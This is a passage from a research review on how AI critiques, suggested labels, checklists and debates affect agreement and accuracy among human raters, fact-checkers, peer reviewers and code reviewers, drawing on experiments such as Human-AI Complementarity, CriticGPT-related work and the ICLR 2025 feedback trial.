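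Riley and colleagues also tested whether raters would accept false marks, which the checks in the ESA-AI experiment had not covered. In one document per language, they marked as major errors one or two words that none of three human raters had considered wrong, and mixed these with a colleague's real marks. Raters left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. In English–German, the median rater kept 13.5% of them, but one rater kept 79%. False marks could therefore cause disagreement mainly because a few raters accept most of them.

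Attitudes to AI may explain some of these differences. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 experiment in which people checked AI-generated labels, participants who disliked AI changed more labels, including some that were right, while those who liked it left more errors in place. The finding is tentative because over half of the participants skipped the attitude survey. If it also holds for critiques, the same critique could make two raters disagree more when one trusts AI and the other does not.

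### Suggested labels and checklists

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gave raters a suggested label, which is less like a critique than a highlighted error is. The label shows the AI's answer but not the basis for it, so a rater can only accept it or work out the answer independently.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports another experiment with suggested labels, involving 410 people. Participants read quotes from community conversations and chose which themes applied, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of friends and family. Some saw no suggestions, some saw a list of suggested themes, and some found the AI's choices already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each quote under each condition, so the data the researchers released could be used to compare agreement directly.

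The suggestions did not save time. In the main experiment, people took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People often adopted the suggestions, and their labels moved towards the AI's. This made the AI look more accurate when the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers. The rate at which people failed simple questions about the task did not change significantly, so the shift probably wasn't because they had stopped reading. When several themes are defensible, a suggestion can lead people to agree on one without correcting anyone's mistake.

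A much smaller check found little effect on agreement. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text and agreed with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled text without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. With only two people and 40 pieces of text, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect.

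Checklists are closer to critiques because they are written and specific. In *TICKing All the Boxes*, Cook and colleagues (2024) had a language model turn each user's request into a list of yes-or-no questions. For a request for a short vegetarian recipe, the list might include "Does the recipe contain meat?" and "Is the recipe short?" They reported that people who scored chatbot answers with these lists agreed with each other more than people who scored without them.

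A checklist lists what raters should look for, unlike a critique, which reports what someone claims to have found. A checklist therefore can't contain a hallucinated flaw, but it can include a requirement the user never had or omit one that matters. Its main advantage for agreement is that it gives raters a common standard, which critiques often don't.

Giving evaluators a common standard does not necessarily improve their judgements. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that, when language models acted as judges, checklists brought the ratings of a Gemma model and a Mistral model closer to human ratings but moved those of a Qwen model further away. People may respond differently, but an experiment that gives them checklists should measure accuracy as well as agreement.

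### What people achieve without AI critiques

People can also point out flaws to each other, and one experiment shows how much this affects agreement. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used language models to find labels that might be wrong in datasets that label whether a text is factually consistent with its source. Two of the researchers independently judged 222 disputed examples without seeing the original label or the models' answer, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed.

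Before the discussion, the two experts agreed on 75.7% of the examples, with a kappa of 0.486. Afterwards they agreed on 93.2%, with a kappa of 0.851, and the number of disagreements fell from 54 to 15. Some increase in agreement was inevitable, since the purpose of the discussion was to resolve disagreements, and the final judgements were no longer independent.

Of the labels that changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent". If the experts had compromised, or if the more forceful one had prevailed at random, about half the changes should have gone each way. Nahum and colleagues explain that one expert had often found an inconsistency that the other had missed. Once someone points out a contradiction between two texts, the other person can check it and will usually accept it if it is real. A good critique could persuade evaluators in the same way.

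The experts had some advantages over a rater who reads a critique. Each expert had already studied the example, while the rater may not have formed an opinion beforehand. The experts could also question each other's claims and withdraw their own. Their discussions apparently also removed some false alarms, since nearly a third of the changes went from "inconsistent" to "consistent". A rater who can't question the critique doesn't have that opportunity.

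The same research shows why agreement before discussion can be misleading. Three crowd workers judged each of 400 examples, and their kappa was only 0.074. Even when all three agreed that a text was consistent, they had all missed an inconsistency in 37.9% of cases, according to both the original and the corrected labels.

Better instructions can also reduce disagreement without any AI help. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators again marked errors and scored translations, this time from English into Japanese. The same translators used both the ordinary ESA procedure and a revised one with clearer guidelines, a detailed tutorial and a scale that described what each range of scores meant. Two raters' scores for the same translation differed by an average of 15.9 points with the ordinary procedure and 13.4 with the revised one.

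In a second part of the experiment, raters saw several translations of the same text side by side. With three translations on the screen instead of one, the average gap between raters fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54. This 24-second reduction is much larger than the six seconds saved in the ESA-AI experiment, although the languages and raters were different. But raters did not become clearly more consistent with themselves. The gap between one rater's two scores for the same translation was 9.7 points with one translation on the screen and 10.5 with three.

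In every condition, raters' scores differed less from their own earlier scores than from other raters' scores. Unassisted ratings in the ESA-AI experiment showed the opposite pattern. The raters in this study repeated their ratings during the same project instead of two months later, so they may have remembered some of their earlier scores.

If a clearer scale or a side-by-side view improves agreement, researchers should compare AI critiques with a well-designed procedure of that kind, not only with raters given minimal instructions.

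### Adding AI ratings to the human ones

Some studies report that AI improves agreement between annotators even though no person changed a rating. They treat the AI as an additional rater and calculate agreement across the human and AI ratings together.

Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, added AI ratings to human experts' ratings of 304 arguments from online debates. Agreement among the three experts alone had an alpha of 0.40. Adding one set of ratings from Google's PaLM 2 model lowered alpha to 0.37, a second set brought it back to 0.40, and five sets raised it to 0.50. The researchers concluded that the model could significantly increase agreement among human annotators.

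The rise comes largely from the model's agreement with itself. The additional sets were repeated runs of the same model, and the alpha among them was at least 0.98. Adding five AI raters to the three experts gives 28 pairs, of which three compare two experts, 15 compare an expert with the model, and ten compare the model with itself.

A rough calculation produces the same pattern. Suppose agreement is 0.40 between any two experts, 0.30 between an expert and the model, and 0.98 between any two runs of the model. With one AI rater, the average over all pairs falls to 0.35, because the model agrees with the experts less than they agree with each other. With five AI raters, it rises to 0.55. Adding more runs would raise it further, even though the experts' agreement with each other stays at 0.40.

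Selecting among human ratings can inflate agreement in a similar way. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also collected ratings from students. When an argument received more than three ratings, the researchers kept the three that agreed best. This may help explain why the students agreed almost as much as the experts, with an alpha of 0.37.

*PADMÉ* (2026), which provides data for testing automatic evaluators of AI agents, replaced a human rater instead of adding AI ones. Three people compared pairs of outputs, and their alpha on the filtered data was 0.383. When the researchers replaced one person with the dataset's synthetic label, alpha rose to 0.496, averaged over which person was replaced. A model's agreement with itself can't explain the increase, because each pair of outputs has only one synthetic label. If alpha is roughly the average of the alphas for each pair of raters, alpha between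 the label and a person must have been about 0.55, higher than between two people.

That is evidence that the synthetic label lies near the centre of human opinion. But agreement among the people was still 0.383, and they had not used the label when judging.

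## When raters agree because they follow the AI

Raters who follow an AI's advice tend to agree with one another whether or not the advice is right. To test whether they are adopting the AI's mistakes, researchers can compare assisted and unassisted raters on the items the AI got wrong. If the assisted raters are less accurate, they are over-relying on the AI.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

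*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison of this kind. Raters saw a user's question, the answer from Google's chatbot Gemini and one sentence from that answer, and decided whether the sentence was accurate. They could search the web. The full set had 1,918 sentences, each with a reference label from three trained fact-checkers. The researchers recruited paid raters through the website Prolific and did not select them for fact-checking skill.

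The AI assistant was a version of Gemini trained for this task. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what the quotations implied about each claim and then judged the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common judgement as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave this answer. The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual unassisted raters.

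Jain and colleagues compared different forms of help only on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, because they wanted to leave the easier sentences to the AI and find the best way to help people with the rest. The AI was right about only 60.5% of these sentences, so it made about 110 errors. That makes over-reliance easy to detect, but the results may not apply to the remaining sentences, where the AI was right about 92% of the time.

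Ten groups of about 70 people each took part. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The table shows how often individual raters were right in three of these groups.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
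| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgement did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and significantly worse when it was wrong (p < 0.001). Raters who also saw the AI's confidence score still did worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the judgement and confidence score did worse on the AI's errors too, though the evidence is weaker (p = 0.042).

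No other form of help did statistically significant harm where the AI was wrong, but some may have done a little. Raters who saw the judgement alone, or evidence and reasoning without a judgement, did somewhat worse than unassisted raters on the AI's errors, with p-values as low as about 0.054. A larger experiment might have found over-reliance in these groups too. Raters who saw only search results, with or without selected evidence, did slightly better than unassisted raters on the same sentences.

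Selected evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy where the AI was right without reducing it where the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that a program checked that every quotation appeared word for word in a search result, whereas nothing guaranteed that the reasoning was sound. Jain and colleagues also point out that they counted the AI as wrong whenever its final judgement was wrong. The evidence behind a wrong judgement may often have been good.

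Raters followed the AI's wrong judgements despite several precautions. The interface warned them that the AI's output could be misleading. Any confidence score they saw was low, because the analysis covers only low-confidence sentences. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus to raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 61% to 67% on sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and judgement still did significantly worse than those without help.

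Over-reliance can do more harm as raters improve. In a later round, after many of the raters had practised, unassisted raters judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly. Those who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, judged significantly fewer correctly, at 70.0%. Seeing only the evidence no longer made a significant difference.

### Agreement in the fact-checking experiment

Jain and colleagues report how often individual raters and majority votes were right, but not how often raters agreed. Because they reduced every rating to "accurate" or "inaccurate", the earlier formula for two independent raters gives a rough estimate of agreement from their accuracy figures.

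| Calculated agreement | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 59% | 53% | 57% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 67% | 54% | 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgement | 76% | 51% | 66% |

True agreement was probably higher in every row, since some sentences are harder than others. But unless the variation in difficulty differed a lot between conditions, raters agreed most when they saw the AI's reasoning and judgement, although they were most accurate when they saw only evidence. A developer who chose the form of help that produced the most agreement would then get less accurate ratings.

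In this calculation, the extra agreement comes entirely from sentences that the AI judged correctly. On sentences that the AI judged incorrectly, the share of raters who chose the right answer fell from 62% without help to about 45% with the AI's reasoning and judgement. Raters remained divided on these sentences, but a majority vote of five independent raters would be right only about 41% of the time, down from about 71% without help.

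When the researchers collected more ratings from people shown selected evidence, individuals judged 75.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, and the majority judged 84.5% correctly. If the five raters had made errors independently and all the sentences had been equally hard, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time. Raters with evidence therefore seem to have shared some errors, but their errors still differed enough for voting to improve accuracy considerably.

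A critique argues for a conclusion, so it is closer to the AI's reasoning and judgement than to the evidence. Under the evidence-only approach, a critic could quote a table of boiling points at different altitudes and let the rater notice that the answer about pasta has the mechanism backwards. This might work for factual flaws, but no quotation can settle how much a nitpick should count.

### Labels with no single right answer

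Over-reliance is harder to define when raters have no reference answers. In the labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, most participants labelled quotes about COVID-19 from conversations in New York, choosing from 20 labels. Most of the suggestions came from GPT-4. The researchers tested the plain list, the highlighted form, and a list with a note that it came from an AI. In a preliminary test, 15 people labelled the same 19 quotes without help. The researchers describe their agreement as "low to medium" depending on the label, without an exact figure.

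Five people labelled each quote. Without suggestions, at least three of them agreed on 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, at least three agreed on 81% to 87% of those labels, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five agreed on 8% of the labels without suggestions and on 38% when the form highlighted them in advance.

The rise from 8% to 38% is the closest the paper comes to comparing agreement, but it covers only labels that GPT-4 suggested. People can also agree that a label does not apply, or agree on one that GPT-4 left out. Overall agreement may therefore have risen by more or less than this.

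The suggestions also changed what the labels appeared to show about the community. Without help, participants labelled 4 of the 200 quotes as mentioning data as a reason for a vaccination decision. With a list of suggestions, they applied this label to 19, which moved it from the rarest of three personal motives to joint second. The CriticGPT researchers feared that critiques might introduce this kind of consistent shift. Participants would have had trouble noticing it, since those with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community.

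The researchers' instructions include an example that people might label differently for good reasons. A speaker says that studies found more heart problems after vaccination, and that they declined the vaccine because heart trouble runs in their family. The instructions classify this as a decision based on data. A labeller might reasonably object that a vague memory of some studies is not data and that the remark mainly expresses mistrust. If three of five people choose the data label, a researcher can see from the split that the label is unclear or that people understand the remark differently. If all five choose it because an AI suggested it, the researcher loses that information and has no reference answer to check whether the labels improved.

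Schroeder and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should treat higher agreement as a sign of reliability only if they are confident that the AI applies a concept more correctly than people do. They give hate speech as an example of where differing views can be worth keeping. The same would apply to many ratings of chatbot answers, such as whether a joke is offensive or an answer is too blunt.

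Showing raters suggestions from more than one model might not preserve the differences between raters. The researchers scored the overlap between sets of labels from 0 to 1. Compared with the labels chosen by a majority of unassisted people, GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 and those from Meta's Llama scored 0.44. The two models' labels scored 0.62 against each other. The models seem to share an understanding of some labels that differs from most people's, so raters who saw suggestions from different models might still shift toward the same labels.

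### Explanations on both sides

One possible remedy is to show raters arguments for each answer. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The model is now obsolete, but the experiment clearly shows the problem and the remedy's drawback. Eighty people, 16 in each of five groups, each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify. ChatGPT's explanations, which drew on passages from Wikipedia, gave the right answer for 78% of the claims.

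| What participants saw | Accuracy where the single explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

When the single explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. Many said they trusted it because it looked convincing or because they knew nothing about the subject.

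Showing people explanations both for and against removed this over-reliance, but it made them less accurate where a single explanation would have been right. Since a single explanation usually was right, overall accuracy was lower with both explanations, at roughly 69% compared with 74% with one. Agreement was probably lower too, since the same calculation as before gives a minimum of 58% with both explanations and 72% with one.

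Participants most often compared the two explanations and picked the more persuasive one. This is a poor test if the model can write a persuasive explanation for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre had the third-most wins of any baseball manager. ChatGPT's explanation for the claim listed him as third, and its explanation against listed him as fifth. A reader with no other source could not tell which rank was made up.

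Wikipedia passages led to less over-reliance than an explanation did, in line with the later DeepMind results, but people took two and a half times as long to judge each claim. Passages can also lead raters to make the same error. For nearly a fifth of the claims, the search missed at least one of the sentences needed to check them, and people were less accurate on those claims.

Jain and colleagues tried a similar remedy. One of their groups saw two versions of the AI's output, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. These raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they did not benefit from it either. They judged 64.9% of the 280 sentences correctly, which was not significantly different from the unassisted raters' 67.3% and was significantly worse than the result with selected evidence. Raters may have ignored the two versions, which together were twice as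 long as any other form of help. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

### Raters with opposed beliefs

Opposing arguments could also make raters disagree more if each rater accepts the argument that fits what they already believe. Two experiments tested people with opposed beliefs, using debates between two copies of a language model. The copies argued for different answers and responded to each other over three rounds. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for the right answer about half the time.

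*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar scientific subjects. Participants first answered a general question, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and were grouped by whether they answered correctly. They then chose between two more specific statements on the same subject, before and after reading the arguments. The gap in the table is the informed or mainstream group's accuracy minus the other group's.

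| Subject and format | Mainstream or informed | Sceptical or misinformed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 2.2 → 2.1 |
| COVID-19, single adviser | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.1 → −8.4 |
| Science, debate | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.7 → 25.8 |
| Science, single adviser | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 22.9 → 24.0 |

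In the COVID-19 experiment, debate made both groups more accurate by about the same amount. This is weak evidence of whether their judgments converged, because they were almost equally accurate to begin with. They may also have been wrong about different claims, which average accuracy would not show.

The science experiment is more informative because the groups started far apart. Debate narrowed the gap by 16 points, mainly because misinformed people changed their minds. Two other sets of participants read debates before a group discussion, and their gaps narrowed by about 12 and 4 points. The gap narrowed in all three cases, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In the main comparison, each group had fewer than 50 people, and the gain was statistically significant only when both groups were combined. The single adviser did not narrow the gap, though misinformed people in that condition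 started with higher accuracy and so had less room to improve.

The two groups moved closer together, but participants as a whole probably did not agree more. Their overall accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Assuming people answered independently, the chance that two of them would choose the same statement fell from 52% to 51%. Before the debate, most misinformed people agreed on the wrong answer, and afterwards they were nearly evenly split.

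Discussion between participants did not improve accuracy. In one condition of the science experiment, groups of two to four people talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate, and their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after. The experts whom Nahum and colleagues studied gained much more from discussion, but they had read the source text and could point to it.

Language models are an unreliable substitute for people in such tests. Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief and then showed them debates. The gap between the two beliefs widened from 78 to 85 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge but narrowed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who used simulated raters to predict whether critiques would bring people closer to agreement could therefore get opposite answers from different models.

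### Rating first without help

Another remedy is to have raters judge an item before they see the AI's view, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that it does not remove the problem. Participants recorded an answer before hearing from the single adviser, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 71 of the 140 cases where the adviser argued against it. They showed some judgement, since they gave up incorrect answers more often, 75% of the time, when the adviser argued against them. Rahman and colleagues had no group that skipped the first answer, so their results can't show how much answering first helped.

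A misleading adviser can also create disagreement among people who all answered correctly at first. Participants with mainstream views abandoned a correct answer 61% of the time when the adviser opposed it, compared with 39% for sceptics.

Rating before reading the critique has a clearer benefit for measurement. Suppose five raters split three to two on an answer, read the same critique and then all fail the answer. A developer who has both sets of ratings can see that the critique changed some minds and ask an expert to check whether the critique was right. But raters have to judge every answer twice, so a developer might do this only for a random sample.

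## AI critiques in peer review and code review

People who review scientific papers or software do much the same work as the raters in earlier sections, but someone else has to act on what they write. An author has to answer a false criticism and a developer has to check it, so even a nitpick takes time. Professional reviewers also disagree a lot without any AI. Kim, Yoon and colleagues report in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

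### How far scientists agree about AI criticisms

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers, and the rest came from three AI reviewers based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers could read each paper, its supplementary files and its code, and could search the web.

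The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated it as significant, marginally significant or too minor to include. If it was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist did the same work independently, so 908 criticisms have two ratings.

| Question | Source of criticism | Number | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
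|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | AI | 340 | 87.6% | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Is it correct? | Human | 568 | 84.7% | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| How significant is it? | AI | 273 | 59.3% | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| How significant is it? | Human | 470 | 60.2% | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | AI | 230 | 94.3% | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | Human | 353 | 83.9% | 0.06 | 0.81 |

Kappa and AC1 differ widely on correctness because the scientists considered most criticisms correct. For human criticisms, chance agreement is about 83% under kappa, so the observed agreement of 84.7% is barely better than chance. Under AC1, chance agreement is only about 17%. Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 for this reason, but it is a poor measure of whether two scientists recognize the same false criticisms.

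Scientists rated significance only for criticisms they considered correct, so the drop from 340 to 273 in the table means that 67 AI criticisms were judged incorrect by at least one of the two scientists. Both rejected 25 of these (37%), and they disagreed about the other 42. Of the 98 human criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 11. Experts therefore usually agree that a criticism is correct, largely because most criticisms are, but they often disagree about which ones are wrong.

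The AI reviewers stated a main point and quoted the passages it relied on, which may have made their errors easier to recognize. The scientists also knew which reviews came from an AI and may have checked those more carefully. The numbers are small, so the size of the difference between AI and human criticisms is uncertain.

All three statistics show that the two scientists agreed less about the significance of AI criticisms than about their correctness. They gave different significance ratings to 111 of the 273 criticisms that both considered correct, but disagreed about the correctness of only 42 of all 340. Part of the difference arises because significance was rated on three levels and correctness on two, which left more ways to disagree about significance. A training session might also have brought the scientists' standards closer together, but Kim and colleagues did not hold one.

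Nitpicks are therefore a likely source of disagreement between raters who read AI critiques. The contractors in the CriticGPT experiments also agreed poorly about nitpicks, though they did no better on hallucinated problems. However, the scientists rated individual criticisms rather than whole papers. Two scientists who disagree about whether a point is marginal or too minor to mention may still give the paper the same rating, but they are less likely to if they disagree about whether its main result is wrong. Disputes about correctness could therefore cause more disagreement about papers than their number suggests.

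### Criticisms that are right but too severe

The AI reviewers wrote fewer nitpicks than people. The scientists rated 8% of the AI reviewers' correct criticisms as too minor to include, compared with 16% for the best human reviewer of each paper and 32% for the worst. One reason is that Kim and colleagues told the AI reviewers to raise at most five issues, all significant. The human reviewers had no such limit, and one made 72 points. However, the AI reviewers were correct less often than the best human reviewers (82% to 86%, compared with 92%).

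The scientists' written comments suggest that the AI reviewers often misjudged how much a true criticism mattered. Of 260 comments about weaknesses, 54 were about not understanding what is normal in the field, and another 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing all the settings needed to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the settings were missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN keep such information internally and the authors were not expected to share it.

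A rater from another field would have little reason to dismiss that criticism. The critique could therefore lead specialists and generalists to disagree even if both accept every fact in it. Kim and colleagues did not test this, because they matched scientists to papers in their own field.

Another 37 comments described cases where the AI reviewer said a paper lacked something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the expert pointed to eight lines that described the correction. Raters can settle such a dispute by checking the paper, so whether they agree depends mostly on whether they all check.

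### Developers who start from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested how an AI review changes what developers report. The researchers inserted 48 issues, including logic errors, duplicated code and misleading documentation, into short programs in Java or Python. They recruited 29 people with professional experience to review the programs and analysed 72 of their reviews.

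The researchers asked each developer to review three programs, and 18 of the 29 developers completed all three reviews. For one program, developers had no AI review. For another, they started from a review by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and could delete, reword or add comments. For the remaining program, they started from a review that identified every inserted issue. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told developers it was generated automatically.

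| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Inserted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines discussed across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |

ChatGPT's reviews led developers to report more issues, but not more of the inserted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. They agreed only modestly (weighted kappa of 0.315), though in only 5% of cases did one give a 1 and the other a 3. Average severity was 2.2 for the inserted issues, 1.8 for the other issues that unassisted developers found, and 1.6 for the other issues from ChatGPT. Assistance therefore mainly added issues of low severity. The differences in time were not statistically significant.

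Tufano and colleagues report that developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the places it had already mentioned. For one Java program, three unassisted developers raised eight issues in places where neither of the other two had commented, while three who started from ChatGPT's review raised only three such issues.

This suggests that reviewers became more alike, but the researchers did not calculate agreement between them, and the line counts are only a rough substitute. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with AI help as without it, so the lower total implies more overlap. But a comment attached to a long function can add dozens of lines to the total, and each condition had an average of only two reviews per program. The developers also did not approve or reject the code, so the experiment can't show whether they would have agreed on a verdict.

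An AI review could make developers agree more about the inserted issues without helping them find more. ChatGPT's reviews mentioned 42% of these issues on average. If each developer kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT mentioned and found 22% of the others, each would find about 50% overall, and two developers would agree on about 72% of the inserted issues. Two unassisted developers who each had a 50% chance of finding any given issue would agree on 50%. Actual unassisted agreement was probably higher, because some issues are easier to find than others, so the real difference may have been smaller.

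The results were more encouraging when developers received the complete review. They usually kept every inserted issue it mentioned, so they must have agreed closely, and correctly, about those issues. But the review included no false criticisms, so they might simply have kept everything in it. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect code themselves before seeing an AI review, for much the same reason that other researchers have raters judge an item before seeing the AI's view.

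### Accepting and dismissing comments

The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. Trębacz and colleagues found that developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's Codex reviewer. These figures measure different decisions, because a comment in the experiment stayed in the review unless the developer deleted it, whereas acting on a comment in everyday use takes the extra effort of editing the code. An acceptance rate may therefore depend as much on what happens by default as on the quality of the comments.

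The acceptance rate also limits how much two people can be expected to disagree. If two developers each accept 89% of comments, they will make the same decision about 80% of the time even if their decisions are otherwise unrelated. If each accepts 52.7%, they will do so about 50% of the time. Neither source had a second developer decide on the same comments in everyday use, so actual agreement is unknown.

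Other workplace studies suggest reasons why developers might respond differently to the same comment. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), experienced developers gave AI reviews mixed assessments. Some complained of irrelevant or completely incorrect comments, including some with the wrong variable types. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, where developers generally preferred to receive an AI review at the start rather than ask the AI questions as they worked. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A developer who knows the code can probably dismiss a false comment quickly, while a newcomer may accept it or spend a long time checking it.

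### AI feedback on reviews at ICLR 2025

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest randomized experiment, which took place at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another major machine-learning conference. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a paper and a human review of it, then privately sent the reviewer suggestions for improving the review. It asked reviewers to make vague objections more specific, pointed out passages in the paper that might answer their questions and asked them to reword unprofessional remarks.

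One reviewer, for example, asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system flagged that the paper already included results for a version of Llama 2, and the reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. Such corrections were rare, because the system had to find an exact quotation before it could flag something a reviewer had missed. One component also removed superficial or nitpicky suggestions.

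The researchers assigned about 22,500 reviews to the feedback group and about 22,400 to the control group. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who updated after feedback added an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers who did not know which version came first preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs, though these pairs came only from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Overall, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions they received.

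Scores hardly changed. Before the authors replied, 8.1% of reviewers who received feedback edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the groups, either before the replies or during the later discussion with authors. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly either. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with none.

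Thakkar and colleagues do not report whether reviewers of the same paper gave more similar scores after feedback. An unchanged average doesn't rule this out. For example, if one reviewer raises a score from 4 to 5 and another lowers one from 8 to 7, the average stays at 6 but the gap falls from four points to two. However, feedback led only about six more reviewers in a thousand to edit a score before the authors replied, so any immediate effect on agreement was probably small.

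The experiment was well designed to test whether feedback on reviews makes reviewers agree more. The researchers divided 11,553 papers, with an average of four reviewers each, into three equal groups in which none, half or all of the reviews could receive feedback. They could have compared the spread of scores in the first and last groups, each with more than 3,800 papers. This comparison still would not have shown the effect of an AI critique of the paper itself.

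Surveys and interviews with ICLR reviewers help explain why scores changed so little. According to *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), reviewers mostly used the feedback to clarify or expand what they had written, not to reconsider their judgement of the paper. Less experienced reviewers were more likely to make changes. If AI critiques of papers influenced reviewers in the same way, they might bring novices' judgements closer together while experienced reviewers kept theirs.

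### AI reviews of whole papers

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI reviews that were closer to the critiques in earlier sections. The organizers of the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) added one clearly labeled AI review, with no score or recommendation, to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Each paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the reviewers and chairs who discussed the surviving papers could read all of these reviews.

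In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones on a five-point scale for finding technical errors. But they considered the AI reviews more likely to overemphasize minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors of their own, by 0.22 points. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, found that their AI reviewers wrote fewer nitpicks than people. The limit of five criticisms may explain much of the difference, since some AAAI respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long and did not distinguish major problems from minor ones.

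Of the reviewers and chairs who responded, 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Respondents may have underestimated how much the AI review influenced them, and they may not be typical of all reviewers and chairs. Biswas and colleagues had no comparison group, because every paper received an AI review. A comparison with the previous year would be hard to interpret, since submissions had roughly doubled and the reviewing committee had nearly tripled.

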